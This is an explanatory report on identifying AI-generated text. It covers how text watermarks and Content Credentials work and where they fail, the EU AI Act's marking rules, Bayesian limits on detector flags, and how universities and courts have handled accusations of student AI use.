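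SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, belongs to the same family. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and picks one through a knockout tournament decided by keyed scores. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text and traces the family back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Google DeepMind checked whether SynthID-Text harmed quality by using it for part of Gemini's traffic and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also asked people to compare marked and unmarked answers side by side. Neither test showed a difference.

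Keyed sampling can reduce variety when a model answers the same request many times. If the key and the preceding words settle every choice, the model gives the same answer each time. OpenAI built its watermark, textGrain, to limit this loss of variety. Xiang Li, the lead author on its technical report, explained the problem in an interview for Fan's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), an article in *China Science Daily*. Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely to complete a sentence about today's weather. Half of the possible keys could give "warm" a 70% chance, and the other half 30%. Averaged over all the keys, each word still has a 50% chance, but any one key favors one of them. Favoring a word more strongly makes the mark easier to detect but leaves the model less freedom in choosing words, so textGrain limits how much of that freedom the mark may use up. Mistral addresses the problem by choosing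 at random from several hidden sets of keys for each request.

Neither approach helps where only one word is right. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code usually carries less of the watermark than prose for the same reason.

### How marks fare in practice

In OpenAI's tests, its text watermark was easier to detect in longer passages. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, textGrain's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where there is less choice of words.

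Editing damages a watermark more than shortening does. In texts of 400 tokens, swapping 10% of the words for synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and swapping 25% cut it to 17%, according to Fan. Detection falls this sharply because each change also breaks the test for the tokens that follow. In a scheme that uses the four preceding tokens, for instance, a token counts towards the mark only if it and those four are all intact. About 59% of tokens meet that condition after random changes to 10% of them, and about 24% do after changes to 25%. A student revising a 300-word passage can easily change 10% of it, or 30 words, without trying to hide anything.

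Developers disagree about which watermark is strongest, and each has run its own comparison. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text. Mistral reports that its own watermark beat both, detecting 91–95% of 256-token texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

On unedited text, these watermark results are not clearly better than Pangram's in Desai and colleagues' test, though that test used different texts. But the two methods fail in different cases. Asking a chatbot to imitate an author sometimes fools Pangram, but the watermark remains because the same software still chooses every word. Rewording by a humanizer destroys much of a watermark, but Pangram worked well against some humanizers.

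A European Commission (2026) study from May concluded that existing techniques for marking text are promising but need further work. Its criteria included how well a mark survives editing, how easily outsiders can check for it, and how hard it is to work out the mark's pattern and forge it. These goals partly conflict, because a public detector lets users keep editing a text until the detector no longer finds the mark.

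### Content Credentials

Files can openly carry a record of their origin, such as Content Credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Some camera makers and photo-editing programs also use the standard. A tool that makes or changes a file writes a note about what it did, computes a short digest of the file's contents, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the matching public certificate. If someone later alters the file's contents, the digest no longer matches.

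Checking a signature requires no secret and doesn't help anyone forge one, so companies can let the public do it. The signed note in Content Credentials comes off easily because it sits beside the picture. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways to lose it. A watermark in the pixels or the sound is harder to remove, and since May 2026 OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to images alongside the signed note. The watermark can still fail, because compression, cropping and added noise can degrade it, as an OpenAI help page acknowledges.

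A valid signature can also mislead. If someone photographs an AI image on a screen with a camera that issues Content Credentials, the file will accurately record that a camera took the photo.

Content Credentials are of little help to a teacher judging an essay, because text copied from a chat window has no file to hold the signed record. The statistical watermark is the only mark that can remain in the copied text.

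### What the law requires

The EU's marking requirement, in force since 2 August 2026, comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. It covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but exempts very short text, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. It applies to the companies that offer the systems, so a student who hands in a chatbot's essay does not break it. Professional users must separately disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission exempts such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

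The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, drafted by independent experts and published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Signatories have to combine signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the legal duty. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says that these companies have to persuade the authorities that their own measures are adequate, and may face more requests for information.

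Providers of systems already on the EU market before 2 August had extra time to add marks, but that period ended on 2 December 2026, according to the law firms Bristows and Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Nobody has to mark content that was already available before August. Most AI text from the last academic year therefore has no watermark, unless it came from Google, which was marking text before the law required it.

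The exact scope of Article 50 is still unsettled. The Commission's guidelines on it are not binding, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

### What the companies mark, and who can check

The three largest providers have made different choices about where to mark text.

| Provider | Text watermark | Where it applies | Who can run a detector |
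|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a version of SynthID-Text | supported Claude models, worldwide | eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | textGrain | eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and API customers anywhere who switch it on | approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | SynthID-Text | most text from its AI | anyone, for photos, video and audio |

Anthropic watermarks text in all regions because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one. Users see no label and cannot turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The watermark covers models as old as Claude Opus 3, both in Claude's own apps and through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In six older models, it may not appear reliably when a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature.

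OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The company has not made it a global default, so an essay that a student in the United States copies from ChatGPT normally has no OpenAI watermark. In October, OpenAI said the EU rollout would take some weeks. On 6 November, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

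Pictures and sound are easier to check. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site checks photos, video and audio for SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao. OpenAI has its own public tool for images and audio, and Anthropic has a free one that reads the Content Credentials on Claude's files.

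Most people have no way to test for Claude's signal in text, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's private preview is open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society groups and educational organisations, and to some companies that have to check their own output. A university can apply, but an individual lecturer will probably depend on the university to do so because the scheme is for organisations. OpenAI decides on applications case by case, and has kept its text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives.

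A detector can identify text from only one company, because each company has its own key. Anthropic's key cannot identify text from ChatGPT or Gemini, even though Gemini's watermark uses the same published method. A college that wanted to rule out the three main chatbots would need three detectors.

### What a detected mark proves

A strong watermark score is good evidence that a particular company's AI chose many of the words, but it doesn't show why. The table applies Anthropic's description of its watermark to seven ways of producing an essay.

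| How the essay came about | Likely result from Claude's detector |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote it and the student pasted it in | mark found |
| The student wrote it in Polish and Claude translated it | mark found |
| The student wrote a draft and Claude rewrote it heavily | mark found |
| The student wrote it and Claude corrected the commas | probably no mark |
| Claude supplied the argument and the student wrote every sentence | no mark |
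| Claude wrote it and the student reworded it throughout | probably no mark |
| ChatGPT wrote it | no mark |

The first three essays would get the same result, though the student did none of the thinking in the first and all of it in the second. A history teacher who allows translation but forbids ghostwriting could not use the watermark to decide whether a student broke the rule. The fifth essay would carry no watermark even though the AI did the thinking, because a text watermark depends only on the choice of words. A watermark check would not flag the student who only had punctuation corrected, though some style-based detectors might.

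Li stressed in his interview that the mark cannot show how much of a text the AI wrote. Two hundred marked words in a 2,000-word essay could be a pasted paragraph, a translated quotation or what is left of a chatbot draft the student mostly replaced. The mark also contains no information about the user. Someone who wanted to discredit a colleague could generate a text with Claude and circulate it under the colleague's name, and the watermark would be genuine.

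Content Credentials have a similar limit. A valid Claude credential shows that Claude processed the file, but Claude may only have converted a human-made chart to another format.

### What a missing mark leaves open

A good deal of AI-generated work carries no mark, just like the work of an honest author. The passage may be too short, or its subject too constrained, for the signal to build up. A user may have reworded or translated the text, whether or not they meant to hide anything. A messaging app may have stripped the metadata from a picture. The provider may also not have applied the mark in that model, product or country.

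Some of these gaps should narrow now that the transition period is over, but the gap left by downloadable models will remain. In the schemes described here, the software that draws each token adds the watermark. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls that software and can leave the watermark out. A missing watermark therefore would not show that a person wrote the text, even if every company that signed the Code complied fully.

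## What a flag or a clean result proves

A detector's flag can be strong evidence in one setting and almost worthless in another, depending on how common AI-generated text is among the items examined and what people did to their texts beforehand. A clean result, meaning the detector raised no flag, is even easier to undermine, because hiding the signs of AI can make it nearly useless as evidence.

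### Why a 1% error rate does not make a flag 99% certain

A teacher needs to know what share of flagged texts are human, which depends partly on how many AI texts there were to catch. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and every essay in a pile is human, it will flag about 1% of them, and every flag will be wrong. People often assume, incorrectly, that a 1% false positive rate makes a flagged text 99% certain to be AI-generated.

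Bayes' rule connects the two figures. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate,

share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The table applies the rule to 10,000 texts and a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Base rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0% |
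| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

The common inference is correct only in the bottom row, where half the texts are AI-generated, as in many of the collections researchers use to test detectors.

When AI use is rare, flags become less reliable, especially those from weaker detectors. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) gives the example of a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of authors who break the AI-use policy and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 5% of authors broke the policy, about four in five flags are correct. If 1% did, the detector flags 160 authors who broke the policy and 198 who complied.

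Vanderbilt University submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), it calculated that the company's AI detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them, given Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1%.

This calculation treats every paper as human-written. That is nearly true for 2022, because ChatGPT was released only on 30 November, so almost every flag that year would have been wrong. If, in a later year, 10% of the 75,000 papers were AI-generated and the tool caught 95% of those, it would flag 7,125 AI papers and 675 human ones. The number of wrong flags would be only slightly lower, but they would make up about 9% of all flags. Vanderbilt's estimate is therefore a fair guide to how many innocent students a tool might flag, but not to how likely any one flag is to be right.

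A student's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with every paper. At a 1% false positive rate, a student who submits 40 honest papers over a degree has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are random. In practice, errors are probably more common for certain writing styles, so most students would have a smaller risk and a few a much larger one.

The percentage a detector displays does not establish whether AI wrote a text either. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI produced the essay, the share of sentences that look like AI's, or a score that merely resembles a probability. Vanderbilt described Turnitin's figure as the share of a paper that AI had written. A figure can be the probability that an essay is AI-generated only if it takes into account a base rate, meaning how common AI-generated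 essays are. If the developers calibrated their tool on an even mix of human and AI texts, it will overstate that probability in a class where few students use AI.

### What concealment and polishing do to the results

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 200 are AI-generated. The rates here are illustrative. Those for humanized and polished essays come from tests on abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, and the rates for student essays could be quite different.

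In this example, 200 of 1,000 students submit AI-generated essays without hiding the signs, and the other 800 use no AI. The detector catches 95% of the AI essays, which is 190, and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, which is 8. So 96% of its flags are right. Of the 802 essays it passes, 10 are AI-generated, or 1.2%.

If 150 of the 200 students who used a chatbot run their essays through a humanizer that leaves only 4% detectable, the detector flags 6 of those essays, 95% of the 50 undisguised ones and the same 8 human essays as before. The detector is still right in 87% of its flags, but it now passes about 146 AI essays, which make up 15.6% of all the essays it passes.

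Finally, suppose that 200 of the 800 honest students wrote their own essays and had AI polish them, as their course allows. The detector flags 64% of the polished essays, or 128, and 6 of the other 600 honest students' essays. Only about 29% of the flagged essays are now AI-generated.

| Average result per 1,000 essays | No concealment or polishing | 150 AI essays humanized | 150 humanized, 200 honest essays polished |
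|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated essays flagged | 190 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Other essays flagged | 8 | 8 | 134 |
| Flags that are right | 96% | 87% | 29% |
| AI-generated essays passed | 10 | 146.5 | 146.5 |
| AI-generated share of passed essays | 1.2% | 15.6% | 18% |

Before the detector runs, each essay has a 20% chance of being AI-generated. If students don't disguise their AI essays, a clean result lowers that chance to 1.2%, which is reassuring. If they do, it lowers the chance only to 15.6%, which is too little to treat the essay as cleared. Disguising AI essays weakens flags much less, because it does not make the detector flag more human ones.

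Flags are poor evidence of rule-breaking when students may use AI to polish their own essays. In the last column, only 6 of the roughly 188 flagged essays had been through a humanizer. The rest came from students who had hidden nothing and had either submitted a chatbot's essay unchanged or only polished their own. A university that investigates only flagged students would question 134 who followed the rules and miss 144 who used a humanizer. If the course banned all AI, 97% of the same flags would point to a student who had broken a rule.

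How much concealment weakens detection depends on the humanizer and the detector. In *IdeaLens*, Pangram detected disguised AI texts almost as well, on average, as undisguised ones. If the detector in this example still caught 90% of the humanized essays, only 2.2% of the essays it passed would be AI-generated. But a teacher rarely knows which humanizer a student might have used, and so cannot tell which of these situations applies.

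### When a second opinion adds evidence

A second detector adds a lot when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, an essay flagged by the detector above has a 49% chance of being AI-generated. A second flag, from an equally good detector with unrelated mistakes, raises the chance to 99%. But if the second detector wrongly flags the same human essays as the first, the chance stays at 49%.

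Two detectors that work in different ways can make nearly unrelated errors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the statistical detector Binoculars and a trained classifier, an open Pangram model, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, and treated every flag as an error. The two detectors had 5,278 flagged pages in common, and about 5,422 would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

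Similar detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' test on TOEFL essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays, according to Schnell. Even with the high error rates in that test, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most if their errors had been unrelated. In *Style as a Confound*, three simple measures of predictability each flagged at least 99.8% of the human texts, so their agreement is not evidence that AI wrote a text.

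Two detectors can also miss the same AI text for the same reason. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, missed 36% of the AI texts that its open model had missed, but only 4% of those that the open model had caught. They left Pangram 4 out of their estimates because including it would "count the same evidence twice". Pangram 4 was much better at correcting false flags, and cleared all 1,593 pages that the open model had flagged in a sample of the old web pages.

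A humanizer that defeats one detector usually defeats another, even when the two have nothing in common. In the second column of the worked example, 15.6% of the essays that pass one detector are AI-generated, and the share is still 15% among essays that pass two equally good detectors. A second clean result is therefore least useful for catching people who use humanizers, the ones a teacher most wants to find.

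Requiring two detectors to agree before acting reduces false flags but misses more AI work. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran four image detectors and a watermark check on 200 AI images and 200 real photographs.

| Checks that must agree | AI images flagged | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| at least one | 98% | 28% |
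| at least two | 91.5% | 2% |
| at least three | 69% | 0% |

The gain from combining detectors, compared with the best single tool, was smaller than it appears in the table. On its own, one commercial detector flagged 84% of the AI images and no real photographs. Ali did not test whether a stricter threshold on one detector would have worked as well as requiring several to agree.

A second reader usually adds less evidence than a second detector. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers judge essays from applicants to an American master's programme, about half of them probably AI-generated. When an officer thought an essay was more likely to be AI-generated than not, the detector GPTZero also classified it as AI-generated 68% of the time. If GPTZero was right, officers were about twice as likely to suspect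 an AI essay as a human one. An officer's suspicion would then raise the chance that an essay was AI-generated from 20% to about 34%.

Readers chosen for their skill, like Russell's five, can add far more, especially if they notice different things. But a reader who has already seen the detector's score is no longer giving an independent opinion. Similarly, if a teacher ran the detector because an essay looked suspicious, that suspicion has already raised the starting chance that the essay was AI-generated, so the teacher cannot count it again as confirmation of a flag.

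### Asking a question, estimating a trend, punishing a person

A flag can justify a private question even when it is probably wrong, because a neutral question does an honest student little harm. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* warns that Turnitin's tool "provides information, not an indictment". A public question does much more harm. Visokay and colleagues write that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denied using AI, and the matter was still unsettled when Visokay and colleagues wrote their paper.

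Detectors are much better suited to estimating trends, because researchers can correct for known error rates across many texts without knowing which verdicts are wrong:

base rate = (share of texts flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the first column of the worked example, the detector flags 19.8% of the essays, and the formula returns the true base rate of 20%.

Isley and colleagues could check f because their 7,462 applications ran from 2020 to 2025. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. By 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme prohibited AI. This is strong evidence of a large rise in AI use. It also shows how much a single flag's reliability depends on the base rate, since a flag on a 2021 essay would almost certainly be wrong, while one on a 2025 essay is probably right.

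A trend estimate fails if the detector's error rates were measured on a different kind of text. Visokay and colleagues set their open Pangram model to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. After correcting for the errors on these older pages, they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

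Concealment can also distort a trend. In the second column of the worked example, the formula gives a base rate of 5.5%, although AI still wrote 20% of the essays. A dean who saw flags fall from 198 to about 62 could easily conclude that students had stopped using chatbots. In the third column the estimate is back up to 18.9%, close to the true rate only because the flags on polished essays happen to offset the humanized essays that the detector missed. Seven in ten flags in that column are on the wrong essays.

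Punishing one person requires much more evidence than either of these uses. Even in the first column, where nobody hides AI use, one flag in 25 is wrong. And a correct flag shows only that AI produced the wording. Schnell distinguishes four claims: that a text resembles AI writing, that AI produced it, that this student used AI, and that the student broke a rule. Each needs further evidence, and a detector can help with the first two at most.

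Turnitin tells universities not to punish students based on its score alone, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Token Runner also quotes a Washington State University memo stating that a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. The university cancelled its detection contract in February 2026.

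Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a series of steps: no action, a request for clarification, a review by people, and a sanction. Each step requires stronger evidence than the one before, and a detector report is never enough for a sanction. They also want institutions to set the false positive rate they will tolerate before any cases arrive, because they can't choose it honestly afterwards.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a judge of the Nassau County Supreme Court in New York annulled a university's finding that a student had used AI to plagiarise. Newsday quotes the judge as calling the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The university had also not properly followed its own procedures, according to the law firm LCW in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, so the ruling did not rest only on the evidence of AI use.

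Evidence that someone can check is stronger. *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), from Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a Dutch student who admitted that ChatGPT had introduced errors while reorganising his reference list. An earlier version of the list had none. His examination board still found fraud, partly because it believed that AI had invented three other sources mentioned in the thesis. The judge searched for them, found all three, and cleared him.

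## Judging students' work

Teachers marking in the ordinary way miss most AI-generated work, even when nobody has disguised it. Many universities no longer accept a detector's score as proof and are turning to drafts, oral questions, supervised exams and assignments that allow AI. A student who hides AI use can get round most of these. Supervised exams are the hardest to get round, but they cannot test a long piece of research and writing.

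### How often teachers notice

In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues asked 89 trainee teachers and 200 experienced ones to tell essays by ChatGPT from essays by students.

| Teachers | AI essays flagged | Student essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 45% | 46% |
| Experienced | 38% | 27% |

The trainees flagged AI-generated and student-written essays about equally often, so their verdicts did not help tell the two apart. The experienced teachers did slightly better, but if 20% of a class's essays were AI-generated, an essay they flagged would still have only about a 26% chance of being AI-generated. Both groups were overconfident in their answers.

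Those teachers knew they were looking for AI, but the markers in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024) were not told that any scripts were AI-written. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues invented 33 psychology students at the University of Reading, had GPT-4 write their answers to unsupervised exams in five undergraduate modules, and submitted the scripts for marking. The markers raised no concerns about 94% of them. On average, the AI scripts scored about half a grade band higher than the real students' work, though they did worse in the final-year module.

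The Reading result measures the whole marking system, which is what matters to a university. Some markers may have suspected a script but said nothing because proving it would have taken hours. The test covered one department in 2023, so the 94% may not hold elsewhere or now. Markers have since seen far more AI writing, but the models have also improved greatly, and the final-year students' advantage may be gone.

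A study for the awarding body NCFE looked at vocational and other courses at level 3, the stage English students usually reach at 18. According to FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*, 43 markers graded almost 1,000 scripts and flagged those they thought were AI-generated. Law scripts were easier to recognise than others. The wrong flags tended to fall on weaker students, whose answers, like AI's, are often superficial and miss the point of the question. A teacher who relies on such signs will therefore tend to accuse struggling students.

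A teacher who knows a student has evidence that these markers lacked, such as earlier essays and remarks in class. If the student's style changes suddenly, it is reasonable to ask about it. But the change proves little, because students improve, get help from friends and write differently for different tasks. Comparing a student's essays also fails if the earlier ones were written with AI.

### What universities learned from detectors

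Washington State University, which cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026, had used it on 148,547 assignments in a single term. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors, the vice provost estimated that almost 1,485 of these were probably flagged wrongly (Davis, 2026). Like Vanderbilt's estimate, this is 1% of all the assignments. At that error rate, the number of wrong flags would be lower if students used AI for some of them.

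It is more telling that the university's hearing boards dismissed a third of AI cases for lack of evidence beyond the detector's score. Those students may or may not have used AI, but the dismissals show that instructors treated the score as sufficient proof and the boards did not. Davis also objected that instructors could see the detector's report but students could not, so students had no chance to explain a problem before the instructor drew a conclusion.

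Some faculty disagreed with the cancellation. In a post to the Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, they pointed out that the university already banned using a score as the only evidence, so Davis was largely arguing against a misuse. Some instructors had used a flag as a reason to spend more time comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. They also asked what would replace the tool in online, writing-heavy courses, which can't easily switch to in-person exams. In its reply, the Senate acknowledged that the mid-semester change had come with very little warning, but it offered no replacement.

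Davis lists six other American research universities that ban the software in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. Token Runner reports that Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detectors and that Cornell's considers them unlikely to work. The University of Oxford's *The question of AI detection* takes the same position on academic decisions. The article, by a linguist at the university's AI Competency Centre, says that no evidence in the past two years has changed the linguist's view that detection is fundamentally flawed. That view is hard to reconcile with the best detectors' results on unaltered English prose. Better reasons for caution are that students can hide the signs of AI use and that AI wording alone doesn't show that a student broke a rule.

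Universities also drop these tools for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so the number of cancelled contracts is a poor guide to how well detectors work. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) cites budget, privacy and equity as well as doubts about how well the software works, and the Canadian university had never switched on the AI detector. Southampton will let its whole Turnitin contract lapse after the 2026–27 academic year. Turnitin had proposed terms that would have let it train AI services on students' work, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026). Turnitin denies the accusations.

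### How accusations fare on appeal

Students who challenge an accusation of AI use tend to do well when the university ignored their evidence, and badly when there was evidence against them besides a detector score. In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published summaries of six complaints about alleged AI use. It also urged universities to consider whether detectors might be biased against disabled students and those whose first language is not English, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. The OIA's *Casework note* describes the number of such complaints as low.

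Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, describes a student whose first language was not English and who told a misconduct panel that they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The ombudsman partly upheld the complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native writers.

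The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises another student's case. Examiners had concerns about the student's dissertation, and in an oral exam the student told them that AI had helped to write it. The declaration form submitted with the dissertation didn't mention this. The university gave a mark of zero, and the ombudsman rejected the student's complaint. Because the university had the admission and the form, it did not need to infer anything from the writing style.

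The New York ruling against Adelphi University also depended partly on how the university handled the evidence. The student had submitted results from other detectors that contradicted the accusation, and LCW reports that the university never meaningfully addressed them. Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* says the court believed this had prevented a meaningful appeal. An Adelphi employee had also told the student by email that he expected the academic integrity office to evaluate the matter independently, which the judge thought weakened the original accusation. The court did not have to decide how accurate detectors are, so the ruling gives universities more guidance about hearings than about software.

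The Council of State, the Dutch court that cleared a student over the errors in his reference list, requires solid evidence of AI fraud. Cursor reports that the court did not clear two other students in the same period. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references.

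Anyone can check whether a cited source exists, but a false reference does not establish who wrote the essay. In another of the ombudsman's cases, a postgraduate whose essay contained references that looked invented blamed careless note-taking, and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university upheld the allegation anyway, according to the OIA. A teacher can avoid much of this difficulty by penalising the false reference itself, which deserves to lose marks under ordinary criteria, whoever invented it.

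### Keeping a detector as a prompt

In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do (2026) defends using a flag as a reason to talk to a student, provided the score is never enough on its own, the institution publishes the false positive rate it assumes, and it gives real weight to drafts and to what the student can explain. Do, who runs an education technology company, also cites a test in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. With so few assignments, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 2%.

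The best argument for this use is that teachers have limited time. Ten-minute conversations with 1,000 students take about 167 hours, which few departments can spare for one assignment. In the earlier worked example, 50 of the 1,000 essays are undisguised AI work, 150 are humanized, and the detector flags about 62. Talking to those students takes about 10 hours. Teachers could instead spend the same 10 hours on students picked at random.

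| How the university picks 62 students | Undisguised AI essays reached | Humanized AI essays reached | Honest students questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | about 48 | 6 | 8 |
| Random draw | about 3 | about 9 | about 50 |

The detector finds more than four times as many AI essays as the random draw and selects far fewer honest students. But the random draw selects more of the students who hid their AI use, because hiding it doesn't change their chance of being drawn. A department that wants to deter concealment could use both. A detector that still caught most humanized essays would do better than the random draw on all three measures.

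Grundy argues in *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities* that a flag biases the rest of the investigation. An investigator who starts from a flag may read each hesitation as a sign of guilt, and the panel that treated a remark about Google synonyms as a confession may have done this. The risk is real, but turning off the detector does not remove it. Investigations would then start from teachers' hunches, and the hunches in Fleckenstein's test were much less accurate than a good detector.

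Also questioning some students chosen at random would help with this problem too. If everyone knows this happens, an invitation to discuss an essay is no longer an accusation. The person asking the questions should not know which students the detector flagged. Most teachers both run the check and hold the conversation, so few can arrange this alone, but a department could.

### Drafts and writing records

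A version history shows when a document grew and changed, and some software also records individual keystrokes. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) describes an essay written over six weeks, with a confused first draft and an argument that collapses in the fourth draft and has to be rebuilt. A humanizer produces only a finished text, with no such history. Goldbach therefore wants universities to grade the drafting along with the result. Goldbach's company sells software for this purpose, and the article gives no figures on how often such records expose a student who cheats.

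A patient student can fake a drafting record, which Goldbach calls the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake. The tool can't do it alone, but a chatbot can write a rough draft and revise it as easily as it can write a final one, and the student can type out the text by hand over several days. The record then shows that somebody typed the words, but not who thought of them. Records do catch careless students, because a pasted essay leaves an obvious trace. They also make cheating slower, which may put some people off.

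Drafts are therefore weaker evidence of honest work when more dishonest students can fake them. Suppose that 20% of essays are AI-generated and that 90% of honest students can show a convincing set of drafts. If only 30% of dishonest students can fake one, seeing drafts lowers the chance that an essay is AI-generated from 20% to about 8%. If 80% can, the chance falls only to about 18%. Missing drafts don't prove AI use either, since more than a third of the students without drafts in the first case would be honest.

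Some honest students write on paper or paste in text they wrote offline. Telling everyone at the start of a course what records of their work to keep is fairer to these students than demanding those records after an accusation. Another problem with recording keystrokes is that it gives a company a detailed record of how each student works. Southampton's dispute with Turnitin was only about student submissions, not keystroke records.

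Drafts and notes help an innocent student only if the people judging the case take them seriously. A student with autism who complained to the ombudsman had given a panel details of their planning and notes for an essay. The panel compared the essay with other examples of the student's work, found misconduct and gave a mark of zero, according to the OIA.

### Oral questioning

Asking students to explain their work tests whether they understand it, which is often what a teacher wants to know. It is a much less reliable test of whether they wrote it, because a student who has carefully read a chatbot's essay can discuss it well, while one who wrote every sentence may freeze. If the teacher allows AI, they can accept the first student's performance, since that student has learned the material, but if they forbid it, they have missed a breach of the rules.

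An oral exam on submitted work is less fair when it is delayed. After Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, the university held an oral exam, decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough to have written it, and gave it a zero. The student replied that the long gap since submission had affected their recall. They had also used the writing assistant Grammarly, which they believed the rules allowed. The OIA found the student's complaint justified. Talking to the student within a week or two of the deadline would avoid the recall problem, and a clear rule about writing assistants would avoid confusion over tools like Grammarly.

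Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. Students working in a second language and some disabled students could be at a similar disadvantage. Teachers can reduce it by sending topics in advance or letting students bring their essay and notes, but these changes also help students prepare to defend a chatbot's work, which makes the exam a weaker check on authorship.

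The best questions to ask a student are about choices the text does not explain, such as what they left out and why, or which source changed their mind. A student who wrote the work can usually answer these, but one who used AI can invent an answer. Oral questioning works best against students who have not read what they submitted. It is unknown how many of those who hide their AI use fall into that group, but a student who disguised an essay has probably at least looked at it.

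### Supervised work

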